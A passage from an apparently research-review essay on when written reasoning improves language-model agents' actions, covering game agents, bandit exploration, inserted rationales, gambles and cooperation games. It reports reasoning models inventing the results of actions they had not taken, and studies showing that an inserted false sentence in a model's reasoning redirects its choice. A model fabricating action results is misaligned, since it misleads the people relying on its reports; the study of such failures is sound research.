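The design also lacks a condition with actions alone, which is the comparison that matters most for judging the value of reasoning. Verma and colleagues changed only the examples, so the models could still write useful thoughts during a game. Their results are good evidence that a prompt's success can depend on examples very similar to the task, and that a plan at the start can be better than thoughts spread through the task. But the results don't show that writing thoughts was useless, and they don't explain the 26-point gap in the original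 experiment, where both prompts used the same chores.

The weaker models also got limited benefit from thoughts because they often failed to turn them into valid actions. Immediately after a thought, 40% of GPT-3.5 Instruct's actions and 80% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's were invalid.

### Thoughts in newer agents

Zhou, Tie and colleagues (2025) did include an actions-only condition in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios*, and compared it with the full loop on 55 items from each of three tasks. The table shows the gain from adding thoughts.

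| Model | ALFWorld | WebShop | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | +7.3 | −7.3 | −3.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +10.9 | −16.4 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +3.6 | +7.3 | +3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | −5.5 | −12.7 | −12.7 |

One item is worth 1.8 points, so many of these differences amount to a few items. Even so, thoughts mostly helped with household chores and mostly hurt with shopping. Zhou and colleagues suggest that shopping is structured and needs little deliberation. They also write that dropping the thoughts improved shopping for both ordinary and reasoning models, but DeepSeek-R1's score fell 7.3 points without them.

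In 2022, thoughts raised PaLM's success rate on WebShop purchases by almost 10 points, from 30%. The newer models succeeded on 71% to 89% without thoughts. The test items differ, but it is plausible that the newer models could already match a product to a description without writing out their reasoning.

The bottom two rows should be read differently from the top two because DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are reasoning models. As in Wu and colleagues' clinical tests, they could still reason when the prompt did not ask for it. Claude's losses may only mean that a second round of reasoning was unnecessary.

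Zhou and colleagues also describe a failure specific to longer tasks. Reasoning models sometimes wrote out a whole series of future actions and made up their results, instead of taking one action and waiting for the real result. In these cases, more reasoning leaves the agent with less information, because it acts on the made-up results.

### Working out the rules of an unfamiliar game

In ALFWorld, a model can rely on what it already knows about kitchens. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that advantage by giving eight reasoning models simple grid games in which colours replaced the names of all objects. Each model had to discover what each colour did and which one it controlled. Each game had nine levels, with new rules in later ones, and the model had to win a level twice in a row to move on.

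In one condition, the models ran with their reasoning mode on, and a program copied the reasoning for each move into the conversation, where the models could read it on later turns. The models solved 11% to 65% of the levels in this condition and 13% to 31% in the actions-only condition, while people solved 75%.

In the actions-only condition, Botos and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode, so the model did no new reasoning before a move, and the conversation contained no reasoning from earlier moves. It still included the earlier observations and actions. The gap therefore measures the combined value of reasoning before each move and having a record of earlier reasoning.

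*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, describes a test that separates the two. The model reasoned afresh at every turn in both conditions, but in one a program deleted its reasoning from previous turns. Keeping the old reasoning consistently improved results, most of all in long web searches and software engineering. The report gives no figures for the improvement, so we can't use it to work out how much of the gap in the games came from the missing record.

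One run by DeepSeek V3.2 illustrates why a record of earlier reasoning might help. The model chose "up", saw the dark blue object move up one square, and concluded that it was playing as dark blue. Later it stepped on a gold object, which it had thought might be treasure, and died. It then reasoned that gold might be an enemy. The model could reread these conclusions when its reasoning was in view, but otherwise it had to infer them again each time from the list of moves and positions, without writing anything down.

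The loss from removing reasoning varied greatly with the model's strength. DeepSeek V3.2, the best player, fell from 65% to 18%, and the largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, fell from 55% to 19%. The weakest model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, solved only 11% with reasoning and must have done slightly better without it, since no model solved less than 13% without reasoning. The effect therefore can't be the uniform collapse that Botos and colleagues describe.

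This is close to the usual capability threshold. Within one family, reasoning made no difference to the smallest model's score and added 36 points to the largest model's. But this threshold is in the ability to use reasoning on this task, and it would not have been visible in the actions-only scores, which were all low. The rules for advancing probably also widened the gap. A model that failed an early level never reached the later ones, so a modest advantage in working out the first rules could lead to several extra levels.

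Even with the mode on, the models reasoned more before some moves than others. In the run that Botos and colleagues plot, DeepSeek V3.2 wrote long passages at the start of an attempt and when something new happened, but only brief ones during routine play. Useful reasoning did not always change what a model did. Some of the Qwen models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after their reasoning had mentioned a shorter one. Larger Qwen models did this less often.

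### Thinking only at some steps

*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's research group Seed, tested a model that plays video games from screen images, using a keyboard and mouse. The model played with no thinking, with thinking at every step, or with thinking only at the steps it chose.

| Thinking | Minecraft success | Doom reward | Racing time | 2048 score | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
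| None | 55% | 13.2 | 12.4 s | 445 | 22 |
| Every step | 45% | 7.2 | 11.3 s | 986 | 68 |
| Some steps | 63% | 11.5 | 9.3 s | 924 | 37 |

In 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles, thinking at every step more than doubled the score. Each move creates a new arrangement to plan for, and the model that could choose when to think did so at every move. In Doom, a shooting game, thinking at every step cut the reward almost in half, partly because it caused delay and partly because the model wrongly concluded that it had already reached a goal and stopped acting. In Minecraft, the model that could choose when to think planned the materials and steps it needed at the start of a crafting task, then carried out the steps without planning again.

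The training favoured occasional thinking. The developers first had the model predict a human player's next action without reasoning, and added thoughts only where it got the action wrong. They kept a thought only if it led the model to the player's action. The model therefore practised thinking mostly at difficult moments, which may have made thinking at every step look worse than it would for a model trained to do it. *Game-TARS* covers only one family of models, so it doesn't show whether stronger models need to think more or less often.

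### Where training on reasoning has its effect

Training an agent to reason before acting can also improve the actions it takes without reasoning. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen3 and Llama models through such training on household chores, simple science experiments and function calls. At each stage, they compared the action a model took after writing its reasoning with the action it took when they made it skip the reasoning by starting the action for it.

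Actions improved during training both with and without reasoning, and those taken after reasoning stayed better by about the same margin as the models became more capable at the task. On types of household chores left out of training, the difference in success stayed about the same from start to finish. GPT-5.4 also compared pairs of actions for the same situation, and it chose the reasoned action about equally often throughout. The usual claim predicts that the gain from reasoning would grow with capability, while on easy tests it shrank.

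Liu and colleagues then replaced a model's reasoning with a passage that supported a different action. As training went on, the models more often took the action they would have taken without the passage. This is probably because an agent's prompt contains the goal, the history and the latest observation, which together often leave few sensible next moves. While writing an action, the models gave nearly 80% of their attention to the prompt and the rest to their reasoning. On mathematics, medical and science questions, which have short prompts, answers given with and without reasoning did not agree more often as training went on.

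This reliance on the prompt hurts performance in unfamiliar situations. When Liu and colleagues trained the models on only the reasoning, not the action, in 30% of the examples, success on kinds of chores left out of training rose from 44% to 52% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 86% to 89% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Success on familiar chores barely changed.

### When another thought is worth writing

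An agent can skip a thought if an earlier one still covers the situation. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how many actions a thought can cover. They took successful runs by the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, deleted all the reasoning after a certain turn, and had the model choose each later action again. Some thoughts were enough for only the next action, while others supported several more. For example, a plan to search three rooms for an object could remain useful until the agent found it or ran out of rooms.

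They then trained the model to leave out thoughts whose removal hardly changed the probability of the later actions. Across four sets of tasks, it performed about as well as a model with standard training while writing 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens. Telling the model without this training to think less often saved little or no reasoning and changed its success rate by no more than about three points on any task. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will skip unnecessary thoughts just because the prompt allows it to.

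Choosing how much to think can raise success as well as save tokens. *Think Fast and Slow* (2026) compares differently trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld. The version that used the shallowest reasoning at every step completed 76.5% of the chores, and the one that used the deepest completed 86.5%. A version that chose a depth for each step completed 92.5%, with well under half as many tokens as the deepest. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) similarly found that, on each task, planning at some intermediate frequency beat both always planning and never planning.

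Reasoning at every step helps when each step poses a new problem, as in 2048, or when the agent is still working out rules it hasn't been told. In most longer tasks, reasoning is most useful at the start, after a surprising observation, and between parts of the job. At other steps, the earlier plan and the latest observation usually determine the next action, so more reasoning mainly adds delay and a chance to write something false. A model's capability affects whether it benefits from reasoning. But training can help smaller models benefit too, as it did for the smaller PaLM models, so a small model's failure with prompting alone is a weak reason to give up on reasoning.

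## Repeated choices under uncertainty: sound reasons and the actions that follow

In a household chore, the latest observation often suggests the next action. An agent has less guidance when it must learn which of several options pays best. The standard form of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options called arms. Each arm pays a random amount around an average that the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the payout of the arm it chose. A choice can therefore be worth making for the information alone, unlike in a one-off gamble. An agent that always picks the best arm so far may never return to a better one that paid badly on its first try, while an agent that keeps trying every arm equally makes no use of what it has learned.

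### A bonus for the options tried least

The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is a standard way to balance exploring against collecting. It scores each arm as follows, and the agent picks the arm with the highest score:

score = average payout so far + √(C/n)

Here n is the number of times the agent has tried the arm, and C sets the size of the bonus for arms it has rarely tried. In theory C should grow slowly with the number of rounds, but a value of 1 works well in practice. The bonus is infinite for an untried arm, so the agent starts by trying each arm once.

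In an example prompt from Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, a model sees five coloured buttons and a history of five presses. Green has paid 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5. Yellow is untried, so UCB presses it next. Suppose that yellow pays 0.2, and that red, which then has the highest score, pays only 0.1 on its second press. The scores for the following press are:

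| Button | Presses | Average | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Green | 2 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Blue | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Orange | 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A greedy agent, which considers only the average payouts, would press red again. UCB presses yellow because a single payout is weak evidence of yellow's true average.

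### One success among many prompts

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether language models explore like this. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chose among five buttons for 100 rounds. One button gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The researchers built 32 prompt designs from five features: the story (buttons or advertisements), a hint about the need to explore, a summary of past rewards instead of a full list, an answer given as probabilities instead of one button, and a request for reasoning. GPT-4 was expensive to run, so they tested it on only ten representative set-ups.

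The main measure was the number of runs in which the model never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. A greedy program fails this way in 48% of runs and UCB in 2%. GPT-4's results come from ten runs each.

| What the prompt added | Runs that failed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Request for reasoning | 50% |
| Summary of past payouts | 60% |
| Hint to explore | 70% |
| Hint, summary and request for reasoning | 30% |
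| The same, with the request repeated at the end | 0% |

Only the last of these succeeded. Two prompts that asked for probabilities also never failed in this way, but under them GPT-4 kept pressing all the buttons about equally often and made little use of what it had learned. The second row probably understates what reasoning can do, because GPT-4 did not reliably write any reasoning unless the prompt repeated the request.

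GPT-3.5 failed even with the hint, the summary and the request for reasoning together. If this reflects a capability threshold, it is a threshold for benefiting from all three combined. The gain from reasoning alone is unknown, because none of the ten GPT-4 set-ups had the hint and the summary without reasoning. Repeating the request comes closest to isolating that gain, but the evidence is limited, with three of ten runs failing without the repetition and none with it. The summary also helped. In a longer test of 40 runs, GPT-4 failed in 12% of runs with the full list and 3% with the summary, with the hint and the repeated request in both cases. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also report that Park and colleagues later got both GPT-4 and GPT-4o to succeed on the same problem by processing the payout history in another way, and that the models failed without the processing.

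The effect of the hint is harder to judge. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled early on a poor arm when they were not directly told to explore, but in the table above the hint alone had no effect.

Even the success depends on how performance is measured, because in the longer test the successful prompt received a lower median reward than the greedy program. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count failed runs instead because rewards in their main tests, with 100 rounds and few runs, were too noisy to separate good methods from bad. They argue that a model that has stopped pressing the best button will eventually fall behind. A 500-round test with the basic prompt supports this argument, since GPT-4 failed in over 60% of runs and received much less reward than UCB. Most of the GPT-4 prompts avoided these failures on an easier problem, with four buttons and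 reward rates of 75% and 25%.

### How many buttons the models tried

Schmied and colleagues changed fewer things at once. They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on the same bandits, with and without a request to think step by step. They counted how many of the ten buttons each model tried in 50 presses and averaged the counts over 64 bandits.

| Gemma 2 parameters | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain |
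|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25% | 40% | +15 |
| 9 billion | 25% | 65% | +40 |
| 27 billion | 25% | 65% | +40 |

All three sizes explored more when they reasoned, so there is no size threshold in this range. The gain grew between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and this wasn't due to different starting points, since all three models had the same 25% baseline when answering directly.

Trying more buttons is useful only if it helps a model earn more. A program that pressed buttons at random would try more than 99% of them and earn little. The Gemma models earned clearly more than random pressing, but they stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses. The reasoning figures may also be slightly too high, because the test program pressed a random button when a response contained no readable choice, and a model that reasons is more likely to reach its 256-token limit before naming a button.

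The labels on the buttons mattered as much as the size of the model. When the ten buttons were labelled with numbers instead of colours, the 27-billion-parameter model tried almost 90% of them when it reasoned, 25 percentage points more than with colours. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found that turning on thinking made later models behave more like people in simple bandits, but that the models still struggled to direct their exploration in more complex ones.

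### Copying and greed

The smallest Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, also tended to repeat whichever choice it had seen most often. Schmied and colleagues showed the models histories of random presses in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row, then measured the probability of each next choice without letting the models reason. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even though another had paid better. The researchers suspect that this comes from training on text, which rewards a model for continuing a pattern.

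The 27-billion-parameter model copied the most frequent button only 14% of the time. Instead, it was greedy, putting too much probability on whichever button had given the best rewards so far. This is a better mistake than copying because it uses the rewards, but the model still gets stuck on a worse button if it hasn't tried the best one.

### Correct calculations, wrong buttons

Schmied and colleagues tested whether a model is greedy because it doesn't know a better method. They told the 27-billion-parameter Gemma to write out the UCB rule, calculate every button's score and then act on the scores, with up to 2,048 tokens for each press. They counted a rationale as correct if the button with the highest calculated score was the right one, and 87% were correct. But even after a correct rationale, the model made the best choice only 21% of the time. It made the greedy choice 64% of the time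 according to the paper's introduction, or 58% according to its results section. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

Schmied and colleagues counted a choice as greedy if it had the highest score among the buttons already tried but was not the best choice overall. That can happen only when the best choice is an untried button. So in most cases the model calculated that an untried button was best but pressed one it had already tried. The percentage also counts the same lapse repeatedly, since a button that the model keeps avoiding is still untried at the next press.

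Consistent with this reading, making the models press every button once at the start improved performance more than any other exploration method the researchers tested. With this change, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB, so it could choose well among buttons it had already tried.

In terms of the earlier decomposition, q (the share of sound rationales) was 0.87, but a (the accuracy after a sound rationale) was only about 0.2. *PaperGuide* (2026) ran a similar test with three arms on a smaller model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which usually failed at the reasoning stage: its reasoning was correct at only 13.7% of steps. After correct reasoning, it chose the right action 41.6% of the time. That is higher than Gemma's rate, but the two aren't comparable because with three arms a model soon runs out of untried ones.

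A model can also fail to carry out a real plan to explore because it lacks information. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), 92% of the models' reasoning mentioned exploring, yet models that reasoned stayed closer to their earlier choices than models that didn't. How strongly the reasoning favoured exploring was unrelated to how new or rare the next choice was. When the models had a tool that estimated uncertainty, reasoning that favoured exploring more strongly tended to precede newer or rarer choices. The plans to explore were apparently real, but without the tool the models couldn't identify which choices would be informative.

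### Rewarding the choice that follows the rationale

Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward, can train a rationale and an action together. Schmied and colleagues applied it to the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models. The models wrote their own rationales and were trained on the reward from the button they pressed, with a penalty for unreadable choices. Both models then lost less reward to poor choices. The smaller one tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons, though it had tried fewer early in training. With short histories, it also picked the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%.

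Giving the model room to reason made a large difference to this training. Without rationales, the trained 2-billion-parameter model barely matched the untrained version that reasoned. With room to reason for 512 tokens per press instead of 256, the smaller model matched the trained 9-billion-parameter model. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%, so part of the earlier greed came from training without a reward for exploring.

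The researchers trained one copy of the model on UCB's choices alone and another on the choices with the calculations written out. Both performed about as well as UCB. Writing out the calculation seems to help a model that has to discover a good strategy, but not one that can learn the strategy by imitation.

Better payouts don't prove that a model has learned to explore. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) examined models trained on bandits by imitation and by reinforcement learning, and linked their improvement to more sophisticated exploitation, meaning better use of the arms they already favoured. Schmied and colleagues say their training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they measured that gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model without that training.

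### Inserting a wrong rationale

Gemma often did not act on its correct calculations. Replacing a rationale shows more directly how much it controls a choice. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Critical Training* with 400 decisions from ALFWorld, the game of household chores used to test ReAct. Each decision offered two actions, one from an expert's successful run and one that Qwen3-8B had proposed. The model chose after writing its own rationale, without a rationale, or after continuing from a plausible but wrong rationale that the researchers had inserted as if the model had written it.

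They compared the original model with a copy trained by reinforcement learning on similar pairs. The reward depended on whether the copy picked the expert's action, not on the content of its reasoning. The table shows how often each model chose the expert's action.

| Condition | Original Qwen3-8B | Trained copy |
|---|---|---|
| Own rationale | 45.0% | 86.5% |
| No rationale | 46.3% | 80.8% |
| Wrong rationale inserted | 2.3% | 50.8% |

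The original model chose no better with its own rationale. But when the rationale was wrong, 82% of the model's choices matched the action it supported, compared with 28% for the trained copy. So a model's choices can depend heavily on its rationale even when the rationale doesn't improve them.

Training changed both effects. The trained copy gained almost 6 points from its own rationale, and it still chose correctly half the time after a wrong one. This matches the earlier finding that agents trained on chores increasingly ignored an inserted passage and relied on the prompt. A model that is better at the task has a stronger basis for rejecting a bad argument.

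The 45% figure comes from pairs that overrepresent the original model's mistakes, because the researchers discarded decisions on which the model had already proposed the expert's action. In complete games, reasoning did help. Asking the model to think step by step raised its success on familiar kinds of chores from 33% to 50%. The same request raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 14% to 51%. The smaller model gained about twice as much, contrary to the usual claim that more capable models benefit more.

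### Borrowing the reasoning from another decision

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a model reasoning it had written for a different decision. The model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, had to cross a small grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It could see the whole grid at every step. The researchers took the prompt from one decision, added the first part of the reasoning from another in which the model had moved in a different direction, and then made the model choose immediately.

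Over 396 such mismatched pairs, the model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had made from the position in the prompt. It usually followed the reasoning about another position even though the prompt showed the correct grid. Adding an instruction to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed the choice in only 5.8% of cases.

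The effect was about as strong with the first tenth of the borrowed reasoning as with the first nine-tenths. That is odd, because in ordinary runs the model gave its eventual move a probability of only 35% during the first tenth of its reasoning. The chosen pairs may not have represented typical decisions.

A single added sentence often changed the model's choice. Okcu and colleagues inserted a line written as if the model had double-checked the grid and found that its second-ranked move was correct. When the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, it switched every time. Even above 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. A similar sentence that named no move changed the choice only 9.6% of the time.

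This sentence states a conclusion without giving reasons, so the experiment shows that the text before an action can control the action, but not that the model weighs the arguments in that text. The model's preferences also shifted in ways that its knowledge of the grid doesn't explain. In 161 cases, its preferred move changed from a good one to a worse one partway through its reasoning. In 66 of those, it still answered all six questions about its surroundings correctly. Three times, it walked into a wall that it correctly reported when asked. But the researchers asked these questions separately, so the model may not have used the same information when it chose.

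### From a reason to an action

Gemma ignored its own correct calculations, while gpt-oss-20b changed its move because of one unsupported sentence. This may be because the inserted sentence named a move just before the choice, whereas a UCB calculation ends in a list of scores. The model still has to find the highest score and turn it into an action, which may mean pressing a button that has produced no payouts. If models mainly follow the last action recommended in the text, good reasons help only when the text also states the right action, and bad reasons that end in a clear recommendation influence the choice just as much. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, and differences between the models could also account for the contrast.

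Accurate information about a situation may not improve a model's choice. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had models play repeated games against an opponent with a fixed strategy, choosing each move by answering with a single letter. A simple classifier could estimate the opponent's strategy from the models' internal activations, and playing the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the models did in about 95% of games. Putting the estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices a great deal but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. In both cases, the models had the information they needed but had trouble using it to choose a good move.

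When a rationale contains a result that a program can read, the program can use it to choose the action. In Schmied and colleagues' test, a program that pressed the button with the highest calculated score would have made the best choice 87% of the time, whereas the model made the best choice after only about a fifth of its correct rationales.

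## Gambles and cooperation games: better by whose measure?

An experimenter can judge a strategy in a bandit task by how much it earns over many rounds. A one-off gamble with known odds is harder to judge, because a sensible person may accept a lower average payoff to avoid the risk of getting nothing. In a game with other players, a choice that earns one player more can leave the group with less. Whether justifying its choice first helps a model in these gambles and games therefore depends on what counts as a better choice.

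### Closeness to an expected-payoff maximiser

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same three pairs of gambles. In one pair, option A has an 80% chance of paying 5,000 and otherwise pays nothing, while option B pays 3,500 for certain. The expected value of A is 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000, so A pays 500 more on average. In another version the same amounts are losses, so B is better on average, losing 3,500 instead of 4,000. The average values in the other two pairs are closer, such as a 33% chance of 100 (worth 33 on average) against a 34% chance of 96 (worth 32.64).

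The researchers compared each model with an imaginary player they call *economicus*, who always picks the higher expected payoff. Maximizing expected payoff is only one standard of good judgement. Someone who needs 3,500 to pay the rent has a good reason to take the certain payment.

Each prompt included one of three instructions before the two options: answer with "A" or "B" only, add one brief sentence of explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. Ge and colleagues asked each version of a question ten times and recorded the share of times the model chose a given option. They then correlated these shares with those of *economicus*, which are always 0% or 100%.

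A high correlation means that a model's choices shift in the same direction as those of *economicus*, but the two can still often differ. Suppose *economicus* chooses option A in the first and third of four questions, and a model chooses it 90%, 60%, 80% and 50% of the time across the four. The correlation is 0.95, but the model agrees with *economicus* only 65% of the time. Ge and colleagues also measured the average squared difference between the model's choice rates and those of *economicus*, and it usually led to the same conclusions.

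### Brief reasons and mathematical ones

The leading reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with *economicus*, while the leading conversational models (those without reasoning training) had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to choose the option with the highest expected payoff.

A one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to *economicus*. A mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back, or further. Either kind of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5 away from *economicus*. Four of the seven reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, barely changed. These models reason before answering anyway, and GPT-5.1 was already so close to *economicus* that it could hardly move closer.

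Ge and colleagues suggest that conversational models lack training in mathematical reasoning, so a request for mathematics only makes them wordier. That doesn't explain why the request also changed the choices of Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think. Both models have such training, and a one-sentence explanation didn't change their choices.

The experiment also didn't control whether the choice or the explanation came first, as the researchers acknowledge. The instruction asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, which encourages models to answer first. When a conversational model does so, the explanation comes too late to affect the choice, so any change must have come from the wording of the request. The finding that brief reasons work better than long ones may therefore partly reflect the wording of the prompts.

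### Pairs of open models

Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of the same open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B) to see what separates the two groups. The reasoning version was closer to *economicus* in all three pairs. Larger models were generally closer too, but size mattered less than the type of training. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B was also closer to it than Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the leading conversational models.

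The reasoning models were also more consistent. Swapping the order of the two options hardly affected their choices but strongly affected the conversational models' choices. This consistency is better evidence of improvement than closeness to *economicus*, because no attitude to risk justifies choosing differently when only the order of the options changes.

Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the groups. But models with this training also write out more reasoning before they answer, so comparing the pairs can't separate the lasting effect of the training from the effect of the writing. The Olmo pair suggests that the writing may matter. Its developers built the conversational model from an early version of the reasoning model, so the two shared some of this training, yet the conversational model's choices were much less like those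 of *economicus*. Later training may also have weakened what it had learned.

The advantage of reasoning models was less reliable when they had to estimate the odds. In some questions, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The leading reasoning models moved moderately away from *economicus*, but most of the open reasoning models moved a long way. Among the open models, those with 7 billion parameters moved more than those with 30 or 32 billion.

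### Economics questions with one right answer

An earlier study, *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), avoided some of the disagreement about standards by using multiple-choice questions with agreed answers. It tested the economic rationality of 14 models, from the 7-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4 Turbo. The questions ranged in difficulty from simple arithmetic or logic to strategy against other players.

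Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters did not reliably beat guessing. This threshold is loose, because the researchers tested no model between 13 and 40 billion. It may also reflect trouble with the answer format more than with economics. A model that knows nothing but always picks an option should score about as well as guessing, but all seven models below 40 billion scored well below that, probably because many of their responses named no valid option.

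Asking for an explanation raised every model's overall score, with the largest gains on easier questions and on questions about common biases in judging risk. In one such bias, the certainty effect, many people prefer a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose the same way both times. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, GPT-4 Turbo's score for avoiding this effect rose from 0.08 to 0.51 when it explained itself. On the corresponding test with losses instead of gains, its score rose from 0.39 to 0.87.

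Raman and colleagues report the size of the gain only for GPT-4 Turbo, so their results can't show whether the gain grew with capability. They also state that every model improved, which is evidence against a capability threshold below which explanations hurt. But if the small models' direct answers were often unreadable, part of their improvement may have come from naming options at all rather than choosing better ones.

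The successor to this test, *STEER-ME*, covers microeconomics, such as how much a firm should produce at a given price. Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on it and counted only the valid options when scoring a response. Model size alone did not predict success. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview did best on all 13 topics it attempted, including some on which every other model scored close to chance.

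On profit maximisation, GPT-4o scored 33.2% when it reasoned with the answer options in view and 27.1%, about two points above guessing, when it saw them only after reasoning. When it could see the options, it put each one into the profit formula and picked the best. Raman and colleagues call this cheating, because the model never works out the optimum itself. That is a fair complaint for a test of economic understanding, but a manager choosing among four production plans could sensibly do the same. So even on questions with one right answer, the value of the reasoning depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

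The more capable models also gave more convincing wrong answers. On one topic, finding the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of satisfaction, about half of the wrong answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were correct solutions to the more familiar problem of getting the most satisfaction from a fixed budget. The share was 23% for GPT-4o mini and 15% for Claude 3 Haiku.

### A game in which keeping your points always pays

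Economists use public goods games to study conflicts between private and common interests. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version in which four players start with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or contributes all of them to a common fund. The fund doubles the contributions and splits the total equally among all four players, including those who kept their points.

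A contribution of 100 therefore becomes 200, and each player receives 50 of it. The contributor pays 100 to get 50 back.

| Other players who contribute | Your points if you contribute | Your points if you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player gets 50 more by keeping their points than by contributing them, whatever the others do. But if all four players contribute, each ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if all four keep theirs.

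Li and Shirado first tested one model, GPT-4o, with and without a request to reason, over 100 games in each condition. It contributed in 96% of games when it answered directly. When it wrote five or six steps before choosing, the rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. In a separate test, they let the model answer and then told it to reflect on its response, consider the outcomes and respond again. This also cut the rate by more than half.

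The model stayed the same, so the requests must have caused the change, but not necessarily by improving its reasoning. Asking a model to respond again may imply that its first answer was wrong. In one example, the last of the five steps was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The prompt had never told the model to pursue its own interest. The model added that aim itself and based the rest of the calculation on it.

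### Comparing different models

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. They added a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other player, who receives double. The table shows how often each model contributed or gave its points.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
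|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Every reasoning model cooperated less, but the first three rows compare models that differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado assume that models in the same family share much of their data and training because they came out close together. They can't check this, and developers train reasoning models further in ways that could change their behaviour in games. Only the last row compares the same model with and without thinking, and its drop is by far the smallest among the pairs that started out cooperative. But in another game, where Claude chose how many of its 100 points to give away, it gave 41 on average without thinking and 32 with it.

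Reasoning reduced contributions in both of the cleanest comparisons, but by different amounts. Writing out steps cut GPT-4o's contributions by almost two-thirds, and the reasoning mode cut Claude's by 6 points.

### What happens to the group

In another experiment, groups of four copies of GPT-4o, o1 or both played the public goods game for ten rounds, without knowing how many rounds there would be. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures seem to show how much more a group earned than if everyone had kept everything, a gain that would reach 4,000 points if everyone contributed in every round. If so, the groups' total points would be about 7,900 and 4,700. The ratio between those totals is much smaller, but the difference is still large.

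In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. But groups with more copies of o1 earned less, and GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on. Playing only with copies of itself, o1 earned less than GPT-4o did when playing only with its own copies. Even judged only by a player's own payoff, the best choice for a single round can be a poor policy when other players respond to it.

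*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in a more complicated game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player chose between two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. In one group, players could also spend extra tokens to reward or punish each other. A punishment cost one token and took three from its target. If nobody used rewards or punishments, each player would earn 52 tokens a round when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed.

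| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
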